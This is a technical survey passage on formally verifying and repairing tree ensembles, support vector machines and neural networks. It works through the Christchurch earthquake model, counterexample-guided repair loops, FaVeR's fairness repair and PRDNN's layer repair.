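Verification time depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of trees. Chen and colleagues prove that it grows only polynomially with the size of the ensemble if the number of inputs is fixed. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into cells, and the output is constant within each cell. An ensemble with four inputs and 2,280 comparisons has at most 571^4 cells, or about 10^11. Testing one point in each cell would be a complete proof, whereas in general no finite set of tests is enough to prove a property of a ReLU network.

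### Searching the combinations

Kantchelian and colleagues write the ensemble as a MILP. Each comparison gets a variable that is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 otherwise. In the two-tree example, p stands for "x is below 2" and q for "x is below 5", and the constraint p ≤ q ensures that q is true whenever p is. Further constraints select one leaf per tree and make it agree with the comparisons on its path. The leaf worth 3 requires p = 1 and the leaf worth 4 requires q = 0, so p ≤ q prevents the solver from selecting both. The solver then searches for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's answer.

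Chen and colleagues turn the problem into a graph by connecting two leaves whenever their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all of them share a region. A possible combination is therefore a set of leaves, one from each tree, that are all connected to one another. Such a set is called a clique. Finding every clique takes too long for a large ensemble, so the method merges a few trees at a time and adds up the highest value from each merged group. This gives a sound bound that becomes exact once all the trees are merged.

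To prove a property of the output's range, VoTE, the tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, first bounds the output by adding up the largest leaf value from each tree. If that bound is not enough, VoTE goes through the trees in turn, narrowing the box of inputs at each comparison and abandoning a combination of leaves when the box is empty. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) adds an approximate check at every stage, so that VoTE splits a region further only when the check is inconclusive.

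*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) verifies individual fairness with Silva, which stacks an ensemble's trees into one very tall tree and computes a set that includes every leaf the inputs can reach. Silva can stop at a time limit and still give a sound result.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes Veritas, which explores the combinations of leaves with the highest scores first. It scores a partial combination by adding the values of its leaves to the highest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. In the example, starting with the leaf with value 3 gives a score of 3, because the only compatible leaf in the second tree has value 0. Starting with the first tree's other leaf gives 0 + 4 = 4. Veritas therefore explores that leaf first and finds an input for which the ensemble outputs 4. This must be the maximum, because a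 score is never lower than the highest output its combination can reach. If time runs out, Veritas still reports upper and lower bounds on the maximum.

The table gives some of the published times. A random forest trains its trees separately on random parts of the data and averages their outputs.

| Method | Ensemble | Inputs | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | 300 boosted trees, depth 8, particle physics | 28 | Exact smallest change that alters the answer | 68 minutes per example |
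| Clique search | The same | 28 | Lower bound, 79% of the exact value on average | 1.29 seconds per example |
| VoTE | 25 boosted trees, depth 10, vehicle collisions | 6 | Robustness around 3,000 test samples | 69 seconds in total |
| VoTE | Random forest of 25 trees, depth 20, same task | 6 | The same | 42 minutes in total |

VoTE scales poorly to many inputs, because the trees then share few inputs and so fewer combinations are impossible. On 784-pixel images of digits, it had not finished listing the combinations for five trees after 72 hours. Veritas scales better. Devos and colleagues tested it on random problems for ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with a 30-second limit, and it found the exact maximum three to five times as often as clique search did.

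### Verifying and repairing an earthquake model

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, shows what these methods can do for an engineering model. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground during an earthquake. The model predicts it from groundwater depth, ground slope, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest free face, such as a riverbank. The data describe 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Kumar wrote four properties:

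- A: if groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the model predicts no spreading.
- B: stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- C: if the site is more than 2.5 km from a free face and shaking is below 0.35 g, the model predicts no spreading.
- D: the same as C, but only for nearly flat ground.

A boosted ensemble of 100 trees was 82.5 percent accurate and violated all four properties. An SMT solver found a counterexample to each within a second. For property C it took 0.19 seconds, while a regular grid of 1.6 billion points took 184 seconds and found none. The grid missed the fault because its points were about 16 m apart and the fault lay in a strip 5 m wide, between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the free face. The ensemble has 2,280 comparisons and at most 10^11 cells. Testing every cell at the grid's speed would take a little over three hours and would be certain to find the fault.

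Kumar then retrained the ensemble with constraints that force the risk to rise with shaking and to fall with groundwater depth and distance. A direct proof of property B on the new model took 480 seconds because it had to compare two copies of the ensemble. Checking each tree separately took 0.6 seconds in total and is enough, because a sum of rising functions also rises. On an ensemble trained without constraints, the separate checks can fail even when the property holds, because one tree's output may fall while the others rise by more.

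The repair fixed only property B, and accuracy dropped to 69.3 percent. Kumar also tried an explainable boosting machine, which adds up functions of one or two inputs each. With constraints on all four inputs, it satisfied B, C and D and narrowly violated A, and its accuracy was 67.2 percent. Because 58 percent of the sites had no spreading, always predicting "no spreading" would be about 58 percent accurate. The constraints therefore removed more than half of each model's advantage over that rule.

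Properties A, C and D have a simpler repair. Each requires the answer "no" in a stated region, so the program can replace any positive score in that region with zero. Kumar mentions such capping as a possible extension. With these caps, the constrained ensemble would satisfy all four properties. The caps would not break B, because property A's region does not depend on shaking, and the caps for C and D lower scores only where shaking is weak. The caps for C and D should also have little effect on accuracy, since the training data had only four sites in that region and none had spread.

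Most of the loss seems to come from property B. Constraining only the shaking input lowered the explainable boosting machine's accuracy from 80.1 to 70.5 percent. The inputs do not include soil type, so the original models may have used shaking as a stand-in for location. If so, better inputs might recover some of the accuracy while preserving property B.

### Fairness and changes to leaves

A sensitivity check tests whether two inputs that differ only in chosen features, such as sex, can receive different outputs. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for one such pair. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for pairs that resemble real data. According to Kumar, this second method scales to 800 trees.

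One pair of inputs does not show how widespread the problem is. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many cells of the input space contain inputs with an unfairly treated counterpart. Their program, XCount, was about ten times faster than general counting programs on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees. A cell with thousands of applicants counts the same as an empty one, so the result is not the share of people affected.

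*Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) presents FairRepair, a program that changes the model. It uses an SMT solver to choose which paths through the trees should lead to a different answer. Suppose a tree approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the approval rate for women must be at least 80 percent of the rate for men. Switching a leaf that holds two men and ten women from refusal to approval raises the totals to 62 men and 50 women, a ratio of 81 percent. This is group fairness, so the result holds only for the people counted. In a forest, the effect of changing a leaf also depends on the other trees' answers.

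### Ensembles trained to be easy to verify

Developers can also avoid the difficult combinations during training. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and Prezza (2023) train "large-spread" ensembles, in which any two thresholds for the same input in different trees differ by more than 2k, where k is the most that input may change. A change to an input can then cross its thresholds in only one tree, so the verifier can find the worst case for each tree separately and combine the results. Verification took seconds on ordinary hardware, and the ensembles were more robust than usual but somewhat less accurate.

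That version worked for ensembles whose trees vote. Calzavara and colleagues extended it to boosted ensembles, where verification takes polynomial time if the change to each input is limited separately. Verification remains NP-hard if the limit applies to the total change across inputs, because the verifier must then determine which trees to target. Even so, their algorithms were up to 100 times faster than existing verifiers on ordinary boosted ensembles.

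The spacing rule is more restrictive when there are few inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1 with k = 0.05, at most ten trees can use the same input. A model with four inputs could therefore have at most 40 trees, compared with 100 in the Christchurch model.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine stores some of its training examples, called support vectors. A kernel function measures how similar each one is to a new input, and the output is a weighted sum of the kernel values plus a constant. With a linear kernel, the sum is a linear model and the endpoint method is exact. The common Gaussian kernel is exp(−D²/(2σ²)), where D is the distance between the input and the support vector and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

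To bound a Gaussian kernel over a box of inputs, a verifier finds the nearest and farthest points of the box from the support vector. Suppose a machine with one input x between 0 and 1 computes

f = exp(−x²) + exp(−(x − 1)²).

Each term lies between 0.37 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds f between 0.74 and 2. The true range is 1.37 to 1.56. f cannot reach 2 because one term equals 1 only at x = 0 and the other only at x = 1. Splitting the input range at 0.5 lowers the upper bound to 1.78, and further splits bring it closer to the true maximum.

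Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, reduce this looseness by tracking how the terms depend on the same inputs. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), they combine intervals with a restricted form of zonotope that has as many shared variables as there are inputs. This fixed number keeps the calculation from growing with every operation. The method is sound, and on handwritten digits it proved robustness for a high percentage of test images compared with results for neural networks. That comparison reflects the precision of the verifiers as well as the robustness of the models. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) presents a later method for the same common kernels and the sigmoid kernel.

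A support vector machine may not be small. If it keeps 5,000 digit images of 784 pixels each, it stores nearly four million numbers.

### Choosing a model for the sake of verification

A linear model or a shallow tree is the best choice if it meets the application's accuracy target, because verification is exact and takes almost no time. A developer who already has a network can train a tree to imitate it. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani cite a case in which an SMT solver took only seconds to prove properties of a tree extracted from a network that plays the video game Pong.

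The case for switching from a network to an ensemble is weaker. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found no benchmark that compared model types on both accuracy and verification, but results on handwritten digits allow a rough comparison. Guidotti and colleagues' smaller unpruned digit network was 98.2 percent accurate, but no verifier solved any of its robustness problems within ten minutes. Chen and colleagues' 200-tree ensemble was 98.0 percent accurate and easier to verify. A MILP solver took about six minutes per image to find the exact smallest change that would cause a misclassification. The ensemble was very fragile, however, because that change averaged only 0.011 per pixel, or about three of 255 brightness steps.

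Training that accounts for the worst nearby input raised the average to 0.264 with no loss of accuracy. Clique search then took 12.6 seconds per image to prove a bound of 0.253. The tests of the network and the ensembles ran on different machines and addressed different questions. Current network verifiers are also much better than those from 2020.

Kantchelian and colleagues also found that ordinary tree ensembles were more fragile at classifying digits than linear models, a support vector machine and neural networks. They repaired a boosted ensemble by adding more than 11 million misleading inputs during training, which made it the most robust model in the comparison without reducing its accuracy.

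Verification time is a poor reason to switch away from a neural network with few inputs, because current tools settle most ACAS Xu properties in seconds. Trees are also bad at approximating smooth functions such as the ACAS Xu scores. A model that people can read may still be slow to verify. Checking property C took 1,331 seconds for Kumar's unconstrained explainable boosting machine, about 7,000 times as long as for the 100-tree ensemble, because the boosting machine's many small steps produced a much larger formula.

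An ensemble makes most sense for tabular data with few inputs, where it is often as accurate as a network. Switching from a network to an ensemble does not correct a fault that comes from the data. For example, a network trained on the Christchurch sites could also have learned that stronger shaking lowers the risk.

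## What repair is, and repair by retraining on counterexamples

When a verifier finds a real counterexample, the simplest repair is to retrain the model with it and verify again. This often works on small models, but nobody has proved that the process always ends for a neural network. A repaired model can also pass the check while becoming less useful.

### The repair problem

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write repair as an optimisation problem. Let θ stand for all the parameters, f_θ for the model with those parameters, and X for the set of inputs that the property covers. A satisfaction function s converts each output into a number, which is negative if the output violates the property and at least 0 otherwise. For the property "the output is at most 10", s(y) = 10 − y is enough. The repair problem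 is to find the θ that

minimises J(θ), subject to s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

J measures how far the model has moved from its old, useful behaviour. It can be the training loss or the distance between the old and new parameters. Without J, many repairs would be trivial, since a network that always outputs 0 satisfies the requirement that its output be at most 10. Parameter distance is only a rough guide to behaviour, because a small change to a weight in the last layer can alter the output for most inputs.

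The condition on s must hold at every point of X, and X usually has infinitely many points. Checking the condition for a single θ is the verification problem.

### Fine-tuning, robust training and guards

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new examples. It lowers an average loss but does not constrain the model's output for any particular input, so the fine-tuned model may still violate the property. Fine-tuning is part of a repair only when a verifier checks the resulting model.

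Robust training trains for the property from the start. For instance, the training program can compute bounds on the outputs for inputs near each training example and penalise the worst output those bounds allow. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) applies a related idea to individual fairness. It starts with a network that a verifier has proved fair for all inputs, then trains it in a way that preserves that guarantee. Both approaches suit a developer who has not yet trained a model, but a developer whose model has passed months of testing would have to give that model up.

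A guard is separate code that checks each output while the model runs and replaces the bad ones. The caps suggested for the earthquake model are guards, and aircraft designers use more elaborate ones. A guard does not change the model, but someone has to know what should replace a bad output.

With a controller, a guard can also act too late. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop. No action can now prevent the collision, so blocking dangerous actions one step ahead does not help. The paper's program, ReachECO, works backwards from the predicted collision to an earlier step at which a different action would still have kept the system safe. It then changes the controller's action only in the regions of the input space that need it. ReachECO repaired controllers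 for three simulated tasks, but it needs a controller that divides its inputs into a finite number of cells and takes one fixed action in each.

### The case for joining repair to verification

A failed proof shows that a model is faulty but does not repair it. The counterexample it produces is useful training data that ordinary data collection might never have found, just as testing on a fine grid missed the fault in the Christchurch model. Collecting real data near a fault can also be expensive or dangerous, as with near collisions between aircraft or overdoses of insulin. Labelling a single counterexample with a simulator or an expert is much easier.

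The verifier can then check the repaired model over the whole input range, which no test set can cover. Small models can be verified quickly enough to repeat this check after every round of repair. At α,β-CROWN's usual speed on an ACAS Xu property, a 20-round repair would need two or three minutes of verification. Guidotti concludes that larger models take too much computation to verify for repeated checks to be practical.

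One objection to retraining is that it can change every parameter, so it may break something that used to work. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "regression fault" for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The paper points out that doctors who have learned when to distrust a diagnostic program may be misled by an updated version with different faults.

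A study by You et al. compared 16 methods for correcting wrong predictions under the same conditions. Methods that retrained or fine-tuned the whole model corrected more errors than methods that changed only some layers or units, and all the methods tended to work better on small models. No method was best at correcting errors while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and backward compatibility. The methods targeted individual wrong predictions, and most did not use a verifier.

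A verifier reduces this risk because it can recheck every property after each round and catch any new fault that violates one. It does not protect behaviour that nobody has specified. For a small model, a developer can specify some of that behaviour with an equivalence property between the old and new models outside the faulty region, although this is harder to check.

A guard may still be simpler, especially when the right output is obvious, such as when the earthquake model should predict "no spreading". In other cases, as with the robot arm, the guard's replacement output satisfies the property but is still wrong. Retraining on the correct position can move the prediction towards the right value and may also improve predictions for similar inputs.

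A fresh training run may be simpler too. Small networks can train in seconds, so a developer could train many from different random starts and keep one that passes verification. This is reasonable to try first, but it repeats any fault that comes from the data. In the robot-arm experiment, none of the ten networks retrained with a random example did as well as the one retrained with a spurious counterexample.

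A more practical difficulty is getting the correct output for each counterexample. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) points out that retraining requires these labels, which may mean collecting more data. A property usually rules out some outputs without specifying the correct one.

### How the loop works

Retraining on counterexamples, which NeVer introduced in 2010, follows four steps:

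1. The verifier checks the model. If it proves the property, the repair is finished.
2. If not, it returns one or more counterexamples.
3. An expert, a simulator or a rule supplies an acceptable output for each counterexample.
4. The training program adds these examples to the training set and retrains the model, and the loop returns to step 1.

If the verifier is sound and the loop ends with a proof, the final model satisfies the property. But adding a counterexample to the training set does not guarantee that retraining will correct the model's output on it. Suppose a model outputs a single parameter c for every input. Its 99 training examples all have the value 10, so training on squared error gives c = 10. An engineer then sets an upper limit of 9 on the output and labels the first counterexample 9. Retraining sets c to the average of the labels, which is (99 × 10 + 9)/100 = 9.99. If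 each round adds one more example labeled 9, then c equals 9 + 99/(99 + n) after n rounds. This is always above 9, so the loop never ends.

If the engineer labels each counterexample 8 instead, the loop ends after 99 rounds. A program that treats the limit as a condition, rather than another example to fit, sets c to 9 immediately. Some later repair programs, such as SpecRepair, take this approach. SpecRepair adds a penalty to the training loss for each counterexample that still violates the property. The penalty doesn't require a label, because the satisfaction function already measures the size of the violation.

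### Counterexamples without a verifier

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) used a sampler instead of a verifier to run the same kind of loop on squeezeDet, a network that finds cars in road scenes. Their program placed one to three cars on a background photograph and varied their positions and the image's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because the program had placed the cars, it could automatically label each counterexample with the correct answer.

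The researchers trained the network on 1,500 of these images. On 750 test images, its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and its recall (the share of cars that it found) were both about 98 percent. The sampler could still collect hundreds of images that the network did badly on, all from the same generator. On one set of counterexamples found by random sampling, precision was 62 percent and recall was 74 percent.

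They then compared two ways of adding 750 images to the training data. Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of existing images raised precision on the counterexample sets by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Counterexamples from random sampling raised it by 14.4 points. The second method had an advantage because the test sets consisted of counterexamples from the same generator.

Accuracy on the original test images did not fall. After three rounds, the best network's precision and recall were both above 99.6 percent. The search for new counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50. They regard the growing search time as an informal sign of increasing assurance. The longer searches suggest that failures had become rarer among the images the generator produces, but the generator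 had only 35 backgrounds and 36 car models.

They also recorded the features of each failure in an "error table" and used it to direct the search. Out of 10,000 attempts, the directed search found 329 counterexamples and random sampling found 103. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that includes both the loop and the error tables.

### Does the loop always end?

Boetius and colleagues analysed a stricter version of the loop, in which each new model must satisfy the property at every counterexample found so far. They call a verifier optimal if it always returns the worst violation. An early-exit verifier returns the first violation it finds, as most available tools do. The table shows what they could prove.

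| Model | Verifier | Inputs the property covers | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression or linear support vector machine | Optimal | Bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU unit | Optimal | A range for each input | Yes |
| Neural network | Optimal | Bounded set | Unknown |
| Neural network | Optimal | Unbounded set | No |
| Any of these | Early-exit | Any | No guarantee |

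The proof for linear models relies on the corners of the input range. The credit score used earlier has two inputs between 0 and 1, so its input range is a square. A linear score always reaches its maximum at a corner of the square, so the worst violation of an upper limit is at a corner. Once the loop has recorded a corner, every later model must satisfy the property there. The square has only four corners, so the verifier runs out of new counterexamples after at most four rounds. This argument fails for a neural network, because the worst violation can be anywhere in the input range and can move whenever the weights change.

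For unbounded inputs, the researchers constructed a network whose repair never ends. In the simplest version, one parameter θ has to satisfy

ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every number x,

while keeping ReLU(−θ) as small as possible. The solution is θ = −1, which makes the second term 1 whatever x is. Suppose that the loop starts at θ = 0. The verifier returns x = 0, where both terms are zero. The cheapest way to correct this is to raise θ to 1, since ReLU(−θ) then stays at zero. But now x = 1 violates the property, so θ rises to 2, and so on. Each repair corrects the last counterexample and moves θ further from the solution. Real sensors have limited ranges, so this example does not settle what happens in most applications.

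With an early-exit verifier, repair may never finish, even for a very simple model. Suppose the model computes θ − x, the output must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and θ should be as close to 0 as possible. The answer is θ = 1. An optimal verifier returns x = 1 in the first round, and one correction completes the repair. An early-exit verifier might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. After each round θ equals the latest counterexample, so it stays below 1/2 and never reaches 1.

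If the loop ends, its result also solves the full repair problem. The last model minimises J subject to a finite list of conditions, and the verifier has shown that it meets all the others too. Adding conditions cannot lower the minimum of J, so no model that meets every condition has a lower J. If training finds only a local minimum, as is usual for neural networks, the result is also a local minimum of the full problem.

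*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to controllers that learn by trial and error. As before, the final controller is guaranteed to be safe if the loop ends, but the loop may not end.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) avoids the loop by replacing the infinite set of inputs with a grid. The method repairs a certificate, a function whose values show that a controlled system stays out of unsafe regions. At each grid point, the method requires a safety margin large enough, given the Lipschitz constant, to cover the gaps between points. A single linear program can then compute the repair. The grid grows quickly with the number of inputs.

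### What happened in experiments

Boetius and colleagues tested the loop on four kinds of small network, using SpecRepair's penalties to remove counterexamples. The digit networks had to be robust to changes of up to 0.03 per pixel around 25 chosen images. The ACAS Xu networks had to satisfy property 2, which concerns a distant, slow aircraft. The database network guides a search for a number in a sorted list by predicting which block of the list contains it.

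| Network | Parameters | Cases | Repaired with an optimal verifier | Repaired with an early-exit verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle collisions | 202 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Database index | 321 | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 34 | 28 | 34 |
| Handwritten digits | 65,000 | 50 | 48 | 50 |

The early-exit verifier did at least as well in every row, despite its theoretical weakness. According to figures that Boetius and colleagues gave in a talk, the optimal verifier needed fewer rounds in 79 percent of the ACAS Xu cases, but the early-exit verifier finished sooner in 97 percent of them. Finding the worst counterexample usually took more time than the optimal verifier saved by needing fewer rounds. Repairs failed because they reached the time limit, which was three hours for the two larger networks, or because training could not remove a counterexample. The researchers saw no sign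 that any repair would have looped forever.

The repairs had little effect on typical accuracy. The digit network was 97 percent accurate before repair, and the median accuracy after repair was between 97.4 and 97.5 percent. For ACAS Xu, Boetius and colleagues compared each repaired network with its original on more than 24 million inputs, excluding the counterexamples. The median agreement was 99.6 percent, but one network gave different advice on about 3.5 percent of the inputs. Some of those changes could matter more than the original fault, which was an unnecessary turn away from a distant aircraft. The researchers repaired the networks only for property 2, so a developer would have to verify the other properties again.

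They also tried falsifiers, which search quickly for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. The loop used the falsifier until it found nothing more and then switched to the early-exit verifier, so a successful repair still ended with a proof. One falsifier, BIM, follows the network's gradients from ten random starting points. It was about ten times as fast as the verifier on the digit network and gave the fastest repair in 70 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for the verifier alone. BIM generally found no counterexamples for the ACAS Xu networks. Another falsifier, SpecAttack, was quick on those networks but sometimes led to more rounds or a slower final proof. A fast search is therefore worth trying on a small model, but which falsifier helps depends on the network.

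Linear models gave the clearest comparison between fitting counterexamples and enforcing the property. In the database task, a second set of models predicts a number's exact position in a list of 190,000, and each model is a straight line. Since a line's worst errors over an interval are at its ends, two conditions per property cover every input. The whole repair is then a quadratic program, a standard problem that a solver can solve exactly.

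| Method | Models within 100 places | Models within 150 places |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros: add counterexamples and retrain | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair: penalise violations | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic program: solve exactly | 72% | 97% |

These figures include models that needed no repair. The quadratic program finds a repair whenever one exists, so no straight line could have met the tighter limit in the remaining 28 percent of cases. Ouroboros therefore missed more than half of the models that could have met it. The researchers allowed Ouroboros five rounds and SpecRepair only two, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. But the single-parameter example shows why simple retraining can be slow.

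### FaVeR and individual fairness

*Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents FaVeR, a program that uses the loop to repair violations of individual fairness. A counterexample is a pair of people who differ in a protected attribute and match within a small tolerance on everything else, but receive different decisions. The verifier combines a logical solver, which chooses which ReLU units are on, with a numerical solver, which checks whether any pair of inputs fits that choice.

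FaVeR adjusts some of the weights directly instead of retraining the network. For each unit, it calculates how much the unit's output differs between the two people in the counterexample. It selects the units whose difference is at least halfway between the smallest and the largest. Starting with the last layer, it lowers the weights going into each selected unit, with larger reductions for units with larger differences. If a change reduces accuracy too much, FaVeR reverses it.

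Fayyazi and colleagues prove that the loop always ends, because FaVeR adjusts each unit at most once, but the network may still be unfair when it does. They also argue that each small adjustment brings the two people's scores closer together. Their proof assumes that raising any of the selected weights would push the scores apart, which need not be true of every weight.

The program did well in practice. The researchers tested 26 networks with 10 to 900 units on four data sets:

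| Data set | Protected attribute | Networks | Already fair | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | Age | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| German Credit | Sex | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Adult Census | Race | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Compas | Race | 4 | 1 | 3 |

FaVeR repaired all 23 unfair networks, taking between 0.2 and 140 seconds for each and reducing accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. Its verifier was on average about 20 times as fast as the one in *Fairify Fairness Verification of Neural Networks* and resolved seven cases that the older tool could not. A competing method, which calculates the smallest sufficient change to the weights, repaired only 60 percent of the Bank Marketing networks, and average accuracy fell from 88 to 28 percent.

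The repaired networks lost little accuracy but may have become much less useful. All four repaired German Credit networks ended with an accuracy of exactly 69.33 percent, although they had different sizes and starting accuracies. The fifth network, which was fair from the start, had the same accuracy. About 70 percent of the people in this data set are good credit risks, so the most likely explanation is that all five networks approve everyone. Such a network is perfectly fair by this definition but useless to a lender. Four of the five Bank Marketing networks also ended with the same accuracy, 86.88 percent. Reporting accuracy separately for good and bad risks would show whether this had happened, and J could include a penalty to prevent it.

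FaVeR also works from one pair of people at a time. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that repairs based on individual samples often don't generalize to new cases, and uses interval bounds to cover a set of inputs around each sample.

A developer who is free to retrain can compare either method with a simpler option, which is to leave the protected attribute out of the network's inputs. If the tolerance for the other attributes is zero, the network will necessarily treat both people in every pair alike. If the tolerance is positive, the network must also give the same decision after small changes to the other attributes, so it would still need verification.

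## Repair by calculating new weights

Retraining may leave a counterexample uncorrected. A solver can instead treat the required output as a condition and calculate weights that meet it, as the quadratic program did for the straight-line database models. For a neural network, this calculation is simple only if the solver changes a single layer. Provable repair methods differ mainly in how they work within that restriction or avoid it. They guarantee the property on a stated set of inputs, which may be a list of points or a whole region.

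### One layer as a linear program

The two-unit network that illustrated bounding has h1 = ReLU(z) and h2 = ReLU(z − 1), with z between −2 and 2. Its output is

f = c1·h1 + c2·h2,

with c1 = 1 and c2 = −2. The output peaks at 1 when z = 1. Suppose an engineer now requires it to be at most 0.8.

For any fixed z, h1 and h2 are just numbers, so f is a linear expression in c1 and c2. The property covers infinitely many values of z, but the output is a straight line from −2 to 0, another from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 2. Each line is highest at one of its ends. New values of c1 and c2 change the slopes but not the places where the output bends, so checking four points is enough:

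- At z = −2 and z = 0, the output is 0, which is always allowed.
- At z = 1, the condition is c1 ≤ 0.8.
- At z = 2, the condition is 2c1 + c2 ≤ 0.8.

The solver minimises the total change in the weights, |c1 − 1| + |c2 + 2|. Absolute values are not linear, but the solver can replace |c1 − 1| with a new variable t and require t ≥ c1 − 1 and t ≥ 1 − c1. The problem is then a linear program with the solution c1 = 0.8 and c2 = −2. The repair of a prosthetic-hand controller in the next section also changes only the last layer.

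### Drawdown and generalisation

The new weights satisfy the property, but they lower the output at z = 2 from 0 to −0.4. If f sets the speed of a motor that must never run backwards, the repair has replaced one fault with another. This loss of correct behaviour elsewhere is called drawdown. It happened here because none of the conditions given to the solver ruled it out.

Requiring outputs of at least 0 adds the condition 2c1 + c2 ≥ 0 at z = 2. The smallest change then gives c1 = 0.8 and c2 = −1.6.

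| Weights (c1, c2) | f at z = 0.5 | f at z = 1 | f at z = 1.5 | f at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1, −2) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| At most 0.8 (0.8, −2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Between 0 and 0.8 (0.8, −1.6) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The second repair multiplies every output by 0.8, including outputs that were already acceptable. If the engineer also wants the output at z = 0.5 to stay at 0.5, then c1 must remain 1, which contradicts c1 ≤ 0.8. The solver reports that no solution exists, which proves that changing the output layer alone cannot meet all the conditions. The engineer has to state the behaviour that matters, but each added condition leaves fewer possible repairs.

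Nobody can list every behaviour worth keeping in a digit recogniser, so researchers usually measure drawdown as the drop in accuracy on ordinary test images after a repair.

Generalisation is the extent to which a repair corrects similar faults that were not used to calculate it. Suppose the engineer knows only that the output is too high at z = 0.9 and repairs that single point. The condition 0.9c1 ≤ 0.8 gives c1 = 0.889. This also corrects the output at z = 0.85, but the output at z = 1 is 0.889, which is still too high.

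### Using a verifier to change weights

A verifier normally holds the weights constant and searches over inputs. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks Using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead held constant the inputs that produced wrong outputs and used a verifier to search for a small change to one layer's weights that would correct those outputs. By repeating the search with different limits on the size of the change, they could get close to the smallest change that worked.

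Calculating new weights is a linear programming problem for the output layer but is NP-hard for earlier layers. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that the method repaired only three points of an ACAS Xu network, even after running for a few days.

The smallest change in weights that repairs a network can still greatly change its behaviour. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, examined digit recognisers that Goldberger and colleagues had repaired. The original network had 150 hidden units and had learned "watermarks", images with arbitrary labels that let an owner identify a stolen copy. The repair had to change the label of each watermark. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 96.8 percent before repair to 87.5 percent after the removal of one watermark, 57.1 percent after five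 and 6.7 percent after 25, which is worse than guessing.

### PRDNN: separating on and off from values

Earlier layers are harder to repair because the output at a given input is not a linear function of their weights. Suppose h2 = ReLU(w·z − 1), with w = 1 originally. Changing w alters how steeply h2 rises, but it also moves the point where h2 switches on, from z = 1 to z = 1/w. At z = 0.75, for example, h2 stays at 0 until w exceeds 4/3 and then starts to rise.

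Sotoudeh and Thakur's program, PRDNN, keeps two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps its old weights and determines which units are on. The value copy calculates the output with the new weights, but each unit is on or off according to the activation copy. At z = 0.75, h2 is off in the activation copy, so its value is 0 for every w. At z = 1.5, it is on, so its value is 1.5w − 1, which is linear in w.

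With each neuron's on or off state fixed, every later layer is linear, so repairing any single layer becomes a linear program. Changing two layers at once would multiply unknown weights together, which a linear program cannot express.

The separation can make the network's output jump, which never happens in an ordinary ReLU network. If w = 1.2, then h2 is 0 just below z = 1 and 0.2 just above it, so the output jumps from 1 to 0.6. The repaired model also stores two sets of weights, and a verifier written for ordinary networks would need changes to handle it.

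For a list of points, PRDNN calculates how much each weight in the chosen layer affects each output at each point. The linear program then has one variable per weight and one constraint for each condition at each point. This also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because the value copy can use the tangent to the curve at the activation copy's input. If the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer of the value copy can satisfy all the conditions.

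To repair a region of inputs, PRDNN divides it into pieces on which the network is linear and applies the conditions at the corners of each piece. This requires activation functions made of straight lines, such as ReLU. In the example, PRDNN checks z = 1 twice, once for each side of a possible jump.

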